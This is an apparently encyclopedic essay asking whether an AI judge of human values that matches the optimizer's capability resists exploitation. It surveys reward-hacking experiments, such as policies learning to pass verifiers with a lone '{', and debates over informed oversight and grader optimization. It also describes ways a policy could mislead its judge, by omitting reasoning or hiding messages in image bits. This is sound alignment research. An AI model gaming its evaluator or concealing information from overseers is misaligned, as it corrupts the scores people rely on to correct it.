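# Whether a value judge as capable as the optimizer resists exploitation

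## What it means to optimize against a judge of human values

A value judge is a language model that scores another AI system's outputs by how well they accord with human values, or with what people would approve of on reflection. Developers use models as judges because human opinion is slow and expensive to collect, whereas a model can score outputs about as fast as another model writes them. They can then use the scores to select the system's best outputs or to train it. Both uses optimize for high scores, but an output can score well without being good. A common hope is that a judge will rarely give such outputs high scores if it is at least as capable as the system it scores and is improved in step with it.

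### Policy, judge and true standard

Suppose a city asks a language model for plans to shorten its hospital waiting lists. A second language model scores each plan from 0 to 1 on whether people would approve of it after full reflection. The model that writes the plans is the policy, the usual machine-learning term for a system that chooses outputs. It is also called the optimizer when the focus is on its search for high scores. The model that scores the plans is the judge. The approval people would actually give after full reflection is the true standard, which the judge only approximates.

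The best-known attempt to define such a standard is coherent extrapolated volition, alignment theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal for what a very advanced AI should do. According to Arbital's wiki article *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, the AI would do what people alive now would want if they knew everything the AI knew, could think as fast as it does and weigh all the arguments, and knew themselves perfectly. It would act on those wishes only so far as most people's would agree. Nobody can run that procedure on a hospital plan, so it can't be used to check whether the judge's score of 0.8 was right.

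If residents scored the plan after the city had carried it out, the policy could earn a high score by manipulating them. The essay *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* describes a remedy in which people evaluate the plan in advance, as they are now, so a plan to brainwash them generally gets a low score. The judge in the hospital example also scores plans before anyone acts on them. This prevents the policy from raising its score by manipulating residents, but it could still write a plan that misleads the judge.

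Exploitation, also called reward hacking or overoptimization, means raising the judge's score without a matching gain on the true standard. Suppose the judge gives slightly higher scores to plans with a paragraph on public consultation, even when the consultation could not change anything. With enough optimization, every plan will include that paragraph. This can happen without the policy intending to deceive anyone, as long as it sometimes produces such plans and they score well.

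*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) measured exploitation using an answer key as a stand-in for the true standard. A 4-billion-parameter model answered grade-school math problems in a format that suppressed its step-by-step reasoning, judged its own answers without seeing the key, and trained on those verdicts. The share of answers it accepted rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while the share that were correct stayed at about 0.20. When Zhou kept the same algorithm and data but rewarded agreement with the key instead, the gap between acceptance and accuracy barely changed.

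### Ways of applying pressure

Best-of-n sampling is the simplest way to optimize against a judge. The policy writes n plans for the same request, the judge scores them all, and the city receives the highest-scoring one. The policy does not change. A larger n means more optimization pressure, because the policy has more chances to produce a plan that the judge overrates.

In reinforcement learning, the policy writes some plans, the judge scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters slightly so that high-scoring plans become more likely. The cycle then repeats with the updated policy. In several recent experiments, the algorithm compares a group of outputs for the same prompt, typically eight, and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

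Reinforcement learning can make a very rare output common, because each step starts where the last one ended. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, searched 174,760 responses from a small policy for tricks known to fool judges, such as a lone "{" in place of an answer, and found 19. At that rate, the policy would hardly ever produce a trick in a short run, so they planted the tricks in its fine-tuning data, each in 0.3% to 4% of the examples. In 12 of the 21 subsequent runs on hard problems, the policy came to use at least one trick markedly more often, and the judge accepted it.

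Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses a language model instead of a person to supply the reward. Constitutional training, in which the judging model works from a written list of principles, is an early form. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) think RLAIF could become the dominant method for tasks without an answer key. They also consider it natural for developers to have one generation of models judge the next, which would tend to make the judge somewhat less capable than the model being trained.

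Researchers usually report how much optimization pressure an experiment applied as a KL distance (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence), which measures how far the distribution of outputs has moved from the original. Each output of the optimized policy is more or less likely than it was under the original policy by some ratio, and the KL distance is the average logarithm of that ratio, in units called nats. At zero nats the distribution is unchanged, and at 6 nats a typical output is roughly 400 times more likely than before. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), picking the best of 1,000 samples gave a KL distance of about 6 nats, and picking the best of 60,000 gave about 10. The paper also found that reinforcement learning needs a much larger KL distance than best-of-n sampling for a similar effect, so distances under the two methods aren't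 directly comparable.

Which judge is best depends on the optimization method. Best-of-n sampling uses only the order in which the judge ranks outputs, and *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a judge with a perfect ranking is always optimal for this method. Reinforcement learning generally also responds to the sizes of the scores, and the same paper shows that a judge with a perfect ranking can produce a worse policy there than a less accurate judge.

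### Four meanings of "as capable as the optimizer"

People who propose to match the judge to the policy do not always say in what respect. At least four are possible.

| Meaning | In the hospital example | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|
| Equal size | Judge and policy have equally many parameters | Ratio of parameter counts |
| Equal skill at the task | The judge could write plans as good as the policy's | Share of problems the judge solves when it has to answer them itself |
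| Equal accuracy at judging | The judge tells good plans from bad at least as well as the policy could | Agreement with an answer key or a stronger judge |
| Equal knowledge | The judge knows everything the policy knows that bears on the plan | No standard measure |

Size is the easiest thing to match, but it is only a loose guide to skill. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, paired a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with a 0.6-billion-parameter judge from a newer model family. The judge solved 58.5% of held-out mathematics problems and the policy solved 61%. Skill can also vary within a single model. The 4-billion-parameter model in Zhou's experiment solved about 21% of its problems with its reasoning suppressed, and about 84% of a related set when it could reason first.

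A judge's accuracy also depends on more than its size. Wang measured how often a judge scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. This measure, called AUC, is 0.5 for a judge that guesses and 1 for a perfect judge. Two 3-billion-parameter judges, one from the Qwen family and one from the Llama family, reached 0.84 and 0.76 on answers from the same policy. Training can also raise accuracy at a fixed size. In *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, fine-tuning a 27-billion-parameter model to rate conceptual arguments closed about half of the gap between it and Claude Opus, a stronger model.

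*Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 judge models on 21 tasks to see whether models that are better at a task are also better at judging answers to it. Overall, they were. But on individual questions, whether a model answered correctly was only weakly related to whether it correctly judged someone else's answer, after the researchers controlled for whether that answer was right. All 11 judges were also too lenient, marking more answers correct than really were, by 11 to 22 percentage points on average. This leniency favors a policy optimized against the judge, because the policy can be rewarded for wrong answers.

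A judge can be more accurate on a fixed test set yet easier to exploit, because researchers measure accuracy on ordinary outputs and a policy under optimization pressure does not stick to those. Lyu and colleagues compared a verifier, a judge that checks answers against a reference, with the base model that other researchers had fine-tuned to create it. The verifier was more accurate (0.979 against 0.933), but it accepted a lone "{" as a correct answer on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the base model. On hard problems, the policy learned to exploit the verifier in all three training runs and the base model in one of three.

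Equal knowledge is the most demanding of the four and probably matters most for plans. While drafting, a policy might work out that its plan shortens the waiting list mainly because discouraged patients will stop applying, and leave this out of the text. A judge of the same size and skill, even an exact copy of the policy, reads only the text and might or might not infer what was omitted. Training setups often create this difference in knowledge. For example, the policy that Kenton and colleagues trained reasoned in private before it answered, and the judge saw only the visible answer. Even a judge that has the relevant knowledge can fail, as the verifier did when it accepted a lone "{" despite having been given the correct answer.

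A judge that starts out as capable as the policy can also fall behind during training, so anyone relying on that match has to keep updating the judge. The judge that Kenton and colleagues used solved about 66% of the mathematics problems in their data and was frozen throughout training. The policy began slightly below that level, passed it after a little training and kept improving.

There is disagreement about whether matching the judge's capability to the policy's limits exploitation. Wang distinguishes a gap account, in which the difference in capability between judge and policy determines how fast and how far exploitation goes, from a judge account, in which the judge's own quality determines this. If the gap account is right, a modest judge is safe enough with a modest policy, and the gap between them is the thing to monitor. If the judge account is right, a weak judge is no safer when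 the policy is equally weak. Upgrading the judge along with the policy would still help, but only because the judge gets better.

### Delay, depth and prevention

A better judge could help in three separate ways, and evidence for one of them is easy to take for evidence of another.

If a better judge delays exploitation, the usefulness of that delay depends on someone noticing when exploitation begins. On mathematics problems, a researcher can check answers against a key and stop optimizing when accuracy peaks. A city using a judge to score hospital plans has no such key, so it can't tell from a rising score whether the plans are improving or the judge is failing.

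A better judge might limit how far exploitation goes. If the judge's errors were all small, the city might end up with padded but serviceable plans even after heavy optimization. Wang measured delay and depth separately, using the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, rescaled so that 0 is the level before training and 1 means the judge accepts every wrong answer. Delay is the number of training steps before this figure passes a threshold, and depth is its average over steps 101 to 150. A longer delay does not always come with less depth. Against the same small policy, the Llama judge of 3 billion parameters took about 39 steps to reach the halfway mark and the Qwen judge of that size took about 26, but their depths were nearly the same, at 0.83 and 0.82.

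A better judge prevents exploitation under unlimited pressure only if a long enough search would never find a plan that the judge scores far above the plan's worth, however unlikely the policy is to write that plan at first. No experiment can settle this by brute force. Gao and colleagues stopped at 60,000 samples, and Wang's runs lasted at most 250 steps. Under the Llama judge, exploitation was still getting worse after step 150.

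### What the different kinds of evidence can show

Theoretical arguments are the only direct evidence about unlimited optimization pressure. They concern whether checking a plan is easier than producing one and whether every learned judge has inputs that fool it. Their conclusions are only as reliable as their assumptions about systems, most of which do not exist yet. The mathematics of selection can show how much a given pattern of errors in the judge would worsen the outcome as the pressure grows, but it cannot be used to determine which pattern a real judge has.

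Controlled training experiments can measure delay and depth because they vary the judge or the policy and keep the rest fixed. They need a stand-in for the true standard. Kenton and colleagues used an answer key. Gao and colleagues used a "gold" judge, a reward model of 6 billion parameters whose verdicts counted as correct by definition, and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. This setup measures the smaller models' errors but not any mismatch between the gold verdicts and what people actually intend, a limit that Gao and colleagues point out. For a judge of reflective approval, that mismatch may well be larger than the errors the setup measures.

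Games and image classifiers are less like the hospital plans, but researchers in those fields have searched hard for inputs that defeat very strong systems, so their results help test whether capability alone makes such inputs disappear. Observations of ordinary training on AI feedback show which weaknesses policies find when nobody has planted any, but usually without a clean comparison between stronger and weaker judges. Studies of judgment without an answer key are closest to the case of interest, but they also make it hardest to establish that a judge was wrong. Kenton and colleagues warn that results from mathematics may not carry over to value judgments, where a judge could find it substantially harder to tell a persuasive or flattering argument from a sound one.

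## The argument that checking is easier than producing

Much of the hope placed in capable judges goes back to informed oversight, a problem that alignment researcher Paul Christiano had set out by 2016. He made the favorable assumption that the judge is smarter than the policy and makes good decisions itself. He then asked how the judge should score outputs so that a policy that learns to score well also learns to behave well. The obvious answer is to let the judge rate each output, which works under one condition.

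### When seeking a high score amounts to good faith

Arbital's *Informed oversight* gives the formal version of the argument. The policy produces an output y with a true worth U(y), and the judge gives it a score B(y), the judge's best estimate of U(y). Suppose the score is efficient relative to the policy, meaning that no information available to the policy would help predict whether a score is too high or too low. Then, given that information, every output's expected score equals its expected worth, so the output with the highest expected score also has the highest expected worth. A policy that seeks only high scores will therefore choose the same output as a policy trying in good faith to do well.

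The judge may still make mistakes under this condition, even large ones, as long as the policy cannot anticipate them. The condition fails if the judge overrates hospital plans that mention public consultation and the policy can detect this. It also fails if the policy has information about its own plan that even a smarter judge lacks, such as that the plan works mainly by discouraging patients. Christiano saw this as the main difficulty.

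His example is plagiarism. A policy asked for an original picture copies an existing one with some changes. It needs only that one picture, but to be sure the result is original, a judge has to consider every picture it could have come from. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) gives the same example with a novel. A system much less intelligent than its human reader could reword an existing book by a simple scheme that defeats a text search. The reader might well miss the copying, though it would be easy to see with both books side by side. The policy has an advantage only because it knows which source it copied, and being more intelligent doesn't tell the judge which one that was.

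In some cases the policy could close the gap by explaining its output. Suppose it outputs part of a filled-in Sudoku grid and deserves a high score only if that part fits a complete solution. The judge may be unable to tell whether it does, but the policy can show it the rest of the grid. Now suppose the judge has to make sure that a picture of a cat carries no secret message in the lowest-order bits of its pixels. If the sender has encrypted the message with a key whose private half the judge lacks, it looks like the random noise that belongs there, however intelligent the judge is. A commenter on the Arbital page points out that there is no short proof that such a picture is clean, only a proof that it isn't, and a policy optimized for a high score has no reason to supply a proof that the picture contains a message. Originality is similar because it also means that something is absent.

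Christiano suggested letting the judge see how the policy produced its output, or training the policy to provide a report with it. For the novel, Taylor and colleagues suggest a list of the works it draws on. But the most informative report sometimes lowers the policy's score, and nobody knows in advance what a report must cover to expose kinds of misconduct that nobody has thought of. A policy may also have memorized the picture in its parameters, so that copying it leaves no visible step to report. Getting a model to report the information it has is a separate research problem.

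Full disclosure might still not be enough. The argument assumes that the policy looks for the judge's errors, but training can also lead the policy to exploit them without any intent to deceive, as with the paragraphs on public consultation. A judge that reads every step of the policy's reasoning would then find no bad intention. One reply is that training is gradual, so a judge could inspect a series of earlier versions and catch such a habit as it forms. But the judge would have to recognize the habit as a problem, and by assumption it overrates the habit.

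The informed oversight argument implies that a judge is safe to optimize against if it has all the relevant information the policy has and if neither the policy nor its training can find the judge's errors. Matching the policy in size or skill doesn't establish that a judge meets either condition.

### Leike's principle

Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, argued in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that evaluation is easier than generation in many domains. If this is true of hospital plans, a judge no more capable than the policy could still catch most of its bad plans, even without knowing everything the policy knows, and matching the two in capability would leave a margin of safety.

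His formal example comes from computer science. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the class whose solutions it can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that NP contains problems outside P, though nobody has proved it. If they're right, there is a large class of problems whose solutions are easy to check but hard to find.

Leike also offers everyday examples. Spectators can tell who is winning a soccer match that they could never play in, and buyers can compare phones that they could never build. His hardest case is academic peer review. Writing a paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, takes perhaps 1,000 hours, and four reviews of it take about 12 hours in all. When separate committees reviewed the same papers, they agreed on whether to accept them 77% of the time. They would have agreed about 62% of the time even if each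 had accepted a quarter of the papers at random. Agreement also doesn't prove accuracy, because two committees with the same weakness for a certain kind of paper will agree about it. Still, the figures support the only claim Leike needs, that a few hours of checking provide real information about months of work.

He names exceptions himself. Writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a squiggle is your signature, and encrypting a picture of a dog is easier than telling whether a block of data is an encrypted picture of a dog. Nutritional supplements are a commercial example, since buyers can't test them without a laboratory and low-quality products are widespread.

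Two of his caveats apply to value judges. Inputs designed to mislead may be much harder to evaluate than ordinary ones, even if they are still easier to evaluate than to produce. It is also unclear how much of the advantage remains when the evaluator can't try things out. A reviewer who can't run a program might find it easier to rewrite it than to spot a hidden flaw. A judge that scores hospital plans before anyone carries them out is in the same position.

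### A program that halts

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, objected that the comparison with P and NP assumes its conclusion. NP is roughly the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so the comparison shows only that checking is easier than producing for those problems.

His counterexample is a problem where checking is harder than producing. It is easy to write a program that halts, meaning one that eventually finishes. It can print one word and stop. But no procedure can determine for every program whether it halts.

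Defenders of the principle reply that a judge doesn't have to rule on every program. If someone submits a program that halts only when it finds a contradiction in arithmetic, the judge can reject it and ask for one that plainly halts. It can do the same with a plan whose effects it can't follow. On this view, the city loses some good plans by rejecting hard cases, but it doesn't let bad ones through.

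Wentworth answered that rejecting unclear cases doesn't help against an adversary, which will look for bad outputs that seem perfectly clear to the judge. He also doubted the everyday examples. He argued that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one because nobody expects reviewers to catch every error, and that if missing one carried a death sentence, almost nobody would feel competent to review. The other side replied that nobody would dare to write papers either if errors in them carried the same penalty.

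The defenders grant that an attacker can hide a flaw in one place while the defender has to search everywhere, but they say a flaw is usually easy to confirm once someone points it out. In the Underhanded C Contest, programmers compete to hide malicious behavior in innocent-looking code, and even laypeople can generally recognize the winning tricks soon after someone explains them. A second model could therefore search for flaws while the judge only confirms what that model finds. Wentworth thought the lack of harder examples was weak evidence, since a flaw that nobody can recognize would not show up as an example. The defenders replied that one can look at cases where the truth comes out later, such as when someone breaks into a piece of software.

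Confirming flaws in a plan shows that it was bad, and fixing them improves it, but others may remain however many are confirmed.

The protection a judge gains from being allowed to refuse depends on how well it can tell what it can't check. The judges that Lin and colleagues tested mostly erred by marking too many answers correct. A stricter judge would have a different problem with hospital plans. Every serious plan has some consequences that nobody can trace in advance, so a judge that refused every plan it couldn't fully follow would refuse all the serious ones. If it refused only the most obscure plans, it would have to estimate the value of the rest, and a policy can exploit those estimates.

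### Good outputs and outputs that look good

A related exchange about research proposals for AI safety included a counting argument. Suppose that, of all texts of 10,000 bits, 2^200 are proposals that look promising to an expert, and only 2^100 of those are also correct. A promising proposal drawn at random would then have a 1 in 2^100 chance of being correct. These figures are invented, but the gap should be enormous in general, because correctness is an additional and complicated requirement. Choosing the proposals that look best wouldn't help, since all of them already look good. More careful evaluation would reduce the number of promising proposals, but perhaps not enough. One participant guessed that 2^150 would still convince a top researcher after five years of study.

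Christiano's side objected that the same counting argument applies to human authors. If it were decisive, nearly everything persuasive that people write would be wrong, and delegating work to other people would hardly ever succeed. They also found it implausible that improving an evaluator makes no difference until it is almost perfect. Wentworth agreed that this was the crux. The reply about human authors was that most of them are trying to get the answer right and can partly observe their own reasoning, whereas optimization pressures a policy only to look right.

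This seems to depend on how often the policy writes each kind of text, which is hard to infer from a count of all possible texts. Suppose 1 in 20 of a policy's hospital plans is sound and gets the top score, while 1 in 1,000 is unsound and gets the same score. Then 98% of the top-scoring plans are sound. For a much harder request, the two rates might be reversed, and only 2% would be sound. Best-of-n sampling is unlikely to find plans much rarer than 1 in n, so the policy's starting habits give some protection. Reinforcement learning can gradually remove that protection, especially if the unsound plans score even slightly higher than the sound ones.

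In this exchange, Leike separated two versions of his claim. In the strong version, people can evaluate well enough that they never accept a bad proposal. He thought this unlikely, though he was not certain that it would fail for the first systems able to do useful research. In the weaker version, people with AI assistance are better at evaluating proposals than at producing them. He was fairly optimistic about that. But resisting optimization requires something close to the strong version, because if the judge accepts even one type of bad plan, a policy can use it repeatedly.

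### Measuring the gap

Researchers have since measured the advantage in language models. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define the generator–verifier gap as the improvement that a judge brings about by filtering or reweighting a policy's outputs. Let J(f) be the average true quality of the outputs of policy f. Give each output a weight w that depends on the judge's score, and let f[w] be the reweighted distribution. Then

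gap = J(f[w]) − J(f).

In the simplest case, w is 1 for outputs that the judge accepts and 0 for the rest. If 40% of a policy's answers are correct, and 55% of the answers that the judge accepts are correct, the gap is 15 percentage points. The relative gap divides this, for each question, by the room for improvement. With 60 points of room, it would be 0.25. The relative gap is fairer to strong policies because when 99% of the answers are already correct, the gap can't exceed one point, and the remaining errors are probably subtle.

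Song and colleagues drew 128 answers per question from models in seven families and had models score them, chiefly on grade-school and harder mathematics. Small models got a fair number of problems right but were useless as judges of their own answers, with a gap that was zero or negative under nearly every scoring method. When models reasoned before scoring, the relative gap rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of pretraining compute, while the absolute gap showed no similar trend. Most models gained nothing from judging their own answers on information retrieval, or on reasoning problems beyond their abilities.

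When one model judged another's answers, the gap grew with the judge's capability and shrank with the policy's. *Variation in Verification* (2025) similarly found that GPT-4o, used as a fixed judge, helped weak-to-medium policies the most. These results support upgrading the judge as the policy improves. But Song and colleagues also tested a judge that always matches the policy, because the same model plays both roles and trains on the answers it has approved. The gap fell to about zero within a few rounds, at least as fast in larger models as in smaller ones. This doesn't show exploitation, since the policy may simply have learned all it could from the judge. It does show that the advantage in checking can run out even when the judge and policy are equally capable.

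Later work suggests that the gap has more than one cause. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight open models 150 invented facts, such as the cure for an invented disease, and tested them throughout training. The models learned to recognize a correct answer before they could produce it, and in most of them the gap closed as they learned the fact thoroughly. Further training on unrelated facts made recall collapse, while recognition declined less sharply. Two families of frontier models, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3, showed the same order, recognition before recall, on stock prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers, which people write about to very different extents. For facts, then, the advantage in checking seems to come from partial knowledge and to disappear once a model knows the material well.

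Models can also be worse at checking than at producing. Davidson and colleagues replaced some of the invented answers with new ones and continued training. The models stopped giving the old answers but went on accepting them alongside the new ones. A judge with this flaw would reward a policy for drifting back to the outdated answer. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) cites an example from software testing, where language models were better at writing test oracles, which are rules for what a program should output, than at telling which oracles were correct.

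The same paper also qualifies the whole argument by pointing out that checking is easy once there is a specification to check against, but writing the specification is itself a kind of production, with the same risk of leaving things out. A value judge works from a list of principles, a rubric or the preferences it learned in training. If these omit something people care about, applying them skillfully won't correct the omission.

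### Where value judgments fall

Davidson and colleagues distinguish three kinds of gap between checking and producing: factual, computational and aesthetic. The analogy with P and NP describes the computational kind. In the aesthetic kind, a person can recognize great prose or painting without being able to produce it. Models have some of this ability, since they can prefer a stronger model's output to their own, but nobody can measure it against an objective standard.

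At first, value judgments seem most like aesthetic ones. Most residents would recognize a humane and sensible hospital plan more easily than they could write one. A judge also does not need great ability to reject an obvious wrong, such as a plan that openly turns away the sickest patients.

Approval after full reflection implies that no further fact or argument would change people's minds. This is a claim that something is absent, like the claims that a picture is original or carries no hidden message. A decisive objection is easy to appreciate once someone raises it, but a judge that has found none can't conclude that there is none. Wentworth made a similar point about furniture. You can tell at once that a chair holds your weight, but it may take weeks for your neck to hurt, and longer to work out that the position of the screen is the cause. His critics answered that the central property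 of a chair is still easy to check. That seems right for chairs, but it is less reassuring for a plan under heavy optimization, because the policy will soon satisfy every property that the judge checks easily, and the remaining differences between plans will be in properties that are harder to check.

There is little direct evidence on whether more capable models gain an advantage here. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), Leike reported that his colleagues at Anthropic had made little progress on what he calls hard fuzzy tasks, though he was more optimistic than ever about alignment overall. They had focused their oversight research on these tasks for much of 2025. Their best guess was that the fuzzy tasks they have labels for don't benefit from reasoning. If so, those tasks can't show whether extra reasoning ability helps a judge when the answer is both unclear and hard to work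 out.

Even a large measured gap would not show that a judge resists exploitation, because the gap depends on the outputs the policy currently writes, and optimization changes those outputs. Under Song and colleagues' definition, the gap for a single question equals the covariance between w and true quality over the policy's outputs, divided by the average of w. It is positive whenever the judge tends to favor the better of those outputs. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) therefore requires that a verifier be efficient and accurate, and that a policy trained against it be unable to collect rewards systematically for false claims. According to the paper, only formal checkers such as proof software, program execution and the rules of games meet the second requirement today.

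If a judge accepts 450 of a policy's 500 good hospital plans and 50 of its 500 bad ones, filtering raises the share of good plans from 50% to 90%, a gap of 40 points. Now suppose one of the 50 accepted bad plans is of a type that always gets the highest score, and training continues until the policy writes only that type. The judge then accepts every plan, none of them is good, and the gap is zero, even though the judge is still right about 90% of the original thousand plans.

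## The argument that every learned judge has inputs that fool it

In 2022 Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued that any judge people can realistically build will overrate some plans, and that a capable enough policy will find those plans. In his terms, an "actor" (the policy) proposes plans and a "grader" (the judge) evaluates them. He was about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an equally intelligent actor, and about 90% confident even if the grader is somewhat smarter.

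### A policy that wants high scores

Turner's first premise is about motive. If the only goal of the policy that writes hospital plans is to get the highest possible score, it has no reason to prefer a plan that scores 0.99 because it is excellent over one that scores 0.99 because the judge made a mistake. If the very highest scores come from the judge's mistakes, the policy is in effect searching for those mistakes.

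He illustrates this with a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. She could raise a child who cares about working hard, or one who cares only about how she would rate his plans. At first the two behave alike. But suppose she has a crush on the gym teacher and, without noticing, rates plans a little higher when they involve him. The second child starts spending time near the gym. If he became extremely intelligent, he might discover that a strange pattern of scribbles on a blackboard makes his model of her return a rating of ten million instead of the usual eight or nine. The first child would never look for such a pattern, because it has nothing to do with working hard.

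Turner therefore sees a fundamental difference between an agent that has a value and one that maximizes evaluations of it. He doesn't object to evaluation itself. Someone who thinks of five outings and picks the one that sounds most fun is using an evaluation, but isn't searching for whatever would produce the strongest possible feeling that an outing sounds fun.

He also sets aside the use of a judge during training, pointing out that rewards shape a policy without necessarily making it want rewards. But selection for high scores can lead a policy to exploit the judge even if the policy doesn't want rewards, though this selection is a blinder search than one by an agent that understands the judge.

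One critic replied that giving an agent values of its own has the same problem. A developer who wants an agent to value diamonds may accidentally reward it for producing pictures of diamonds, and the agent may learn to value pictures instead. Turner answered that slightly wrong values can still lead to good outcomes, whereas a single badly overrated plan can ruin a search for the highest score. The critic responded that a judge doesn't have to be perfect either, only robust enough that this particular agent can't exploit its remaining errors. People who want to match the judge to the policy are hoping for this level of robustness.

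Wei Dai doubted that having values protects an agent from fooling itself. He pointed out that people have values, yet they fall for cults and destructive ideologies, some of which began with someone sincerely trying to answer a hard question. An AI that did as much thinking as a whole society, he argued, might come across such ideas just as often. Turner accepted that this happens and raised his estimate of how common dangerous ideas are. But he maintained that an agent with values at least tries to avoid being fooled, unlike one that maximizes evaluations, which tries to fool its evaluator.

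### Too many plans to judge correctly

The second premise is that the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length. A policy that chooses among 10 actions at each of 50 steps has 10^50 possible plans. A 500-word text from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10^2000 forms. Most of these are gibberish, but the judge would have to score all of them sensibly after learning from a tiny fraction.

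Turner concludes from this that no feasible judge is right about every plan, which is his third premise. He doesn't claim that such a judge is mathematically impossible. He conceded this when someone raised the example of a judge that scores one listed plan 1 and everything else 0, which can't be fooled. But that judge is useless to a city that wants plans it couldn't have written itself. Turner also expects little trouble when the policy has only a few actions to choose from, but he thinks three paragraphs of English already leave enough room for a smart policy to find something that fools the judge.

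Turner thinks simpler goals would not help much. A superintelligent actor would exploit a grader of plans for making diamonds, petting dogs or planting flowers, just as it would exploit a grader of human values. If so, the difficulty comes more from maximizing evaluations over a huge space of plans than from the complexity of human values. Turner supports this with imagined cases, so it is an intuition about what a very capable search would find.

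Paul Christiano was unconvinced because he saw no connection between how open-ended a domain is and how easily a policy can manipulate a judge that assesses plans before anyone acts on them. Turner answered that more can happen in an open-ended domain, and that it is probably much harder to manipulate an evaluator with a position in a video game than with a real situation that plays on the evaluator's insecurities.

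Christiano's larger objection was practical. Searching for plans that score well is useful, so people will probably build systems that do it. Unless planning proves unnecessary or everyone can be persuaded to give it up, somebody has to work out how to get its benefits safely. Another commenter added that an AI that doesn't search for the best plan would lose out to one that does. Turner thought this was backwards, because a system that searches every plan has to put effort into defending its own evaluations against the search. People usually consider two or three plans, and most of the skill lies in coming up with them. His critics pointed out that something still has to select those two or three plans, and that this selection can also go wrong.

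Wei Dai compared the judge to a charitable funder. Some proposals are written to exploit how funders make decisions, yet nobody concludes that grant-making is doomed. Funders try to make their evaluations harder to game. Turner replied that funders have no choice, since the world already contains people who want their money. Someone designing a system from scratch does have a choice, he argued, and would be foolish to include an applicant that cares only about winning grants and may become smart enough to write out the funders' decision procedure. His argument is a good reason to look for other designs. But a developer who has already decided to train a policy against a judge is in the funder's position and can only make the judge harder to fool.

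### Why he thinks a better judge is not enough

Turner's fourth premise is that improving the judge does not solve the problem. He imagines enhanced humans who spend 5,000 years considering a plan before they score it. He argues that among exponentially many plans, there is one that would impair their thinking, make them stop early and get them to write down an enormous number as its score.

A commenter replied that he would spend the first 4,999 years carefully improving himself and his AI helpers before looking at the plan. If he still wasn't sure he could evaluate it safely, he would return an error code without reading it. Turner answered that the evaluator still gets hacked unless the whole procedure is a perfectly robust function from plans to grades.

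The argument seems too strong for plans the evaluator never reads, since their contents can't influence it. The danger is that the evaluator reads other plans because it judges that it has become secure, and if that judgment is wrong, the policy can exploit it through them.

Turner also considered the proposal to make the actor and the grader smarter together, so that the actor can never exploit the current grader. He argued that evaluating plans is no longer easier than generating them once the generator knows how the evaluator works and is trying to defeat it. A human judge isn't secure against an equally intelligent human who wants only a high rating, and he saw no reason for this to improve as both become more capable.

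This part of his argument bears most directly on matching but is the least developed. Whether matching works depends on how fast the remaining errors become harder to find as the judge improves, and how fast the policy gets better at finding them. The human comparison suggests that matching isn't enough at one level of ability, but it doesn't show which happens faster.

Turner applies his argument to indirect normativity, which defines an AI's goal by what some idealized process would conclude, as in coherent extrapolated volition, instead of writing the values down. He thinks the argument rules out any version in which the AI looks for plans that the process would rate highly, even if the process is a simulated civilization of superintelligent humans. He exempts a version in which the AI works out what program such a civilization would recommend, runs it and shuts itself off. The AI doesn't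 choose what the civilization evaluates there, so it can't seek out inputs that would mislead the civilization. A value judge that scores a policy's hospital plans is the kind of setup he rejects.

### When a proxy can't mislead

Several researchers have proved formal results related to Turner's third premise. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Skalse, Howe and colleagues asked when it is safe to optimize a proxy reward, such as a judge's score, in place of the true one. Let J₁(π) be the average true reward of a policy π and J₂(π) its average proxy reward. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ for which

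J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In other words, some change of policy raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable.

The main theorem applies to any set of policies that contains at least one policy together with every policy made by slightly changing its action probabilities. On such a set, an unhackable proxy either gives every policy the same value or ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. The same result holds when only policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy, or only nearly deterministic ones, are considered.

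A judge can rank every output correctly and still be hackable, because policies can mix outputs. Suppose three hospital plans, A, B and C, have true worths of 1, 0.6 and 0, and the judge scores them 1, 0.7 and 0. The judge ranks them correctly. A policy that writes A 65% of the time and C the rest averages 0.65 on both measures. Switching to a policy that always writes B raises the judge's score to 0.7 but lowers the true worth to 0.6, so the judge is hackable. If the scores for A and C stay the same, the judge would have to score B at exactly 0.6 to be unhackable.

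With a finite set of policies, there is always an unhackable proxy that is nontrivial and ranks some policies differently from the true reward. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A proxy that counts only the attic and bedroom is unhackable, because it never scores a worse set of rooms higher than a better one. Counting only the attic makes the proxy hackable, because a clean attic then scores higher than a clean bedroom and kitchen together. A language model assigns probabilities to its outputs, so the theorem about mixtures probably fits it better.

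Almost no learned judge, however capable, could meet the theorem's standard, which counts even very small losses. In the example with three plans, a policy that kept optimizing would end up always writing A, the best plan. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict and stress that a hackable reward is far from certain to lead to hacking. Their results cover finite environments and make no assumption about which policies an optimizer will reach.

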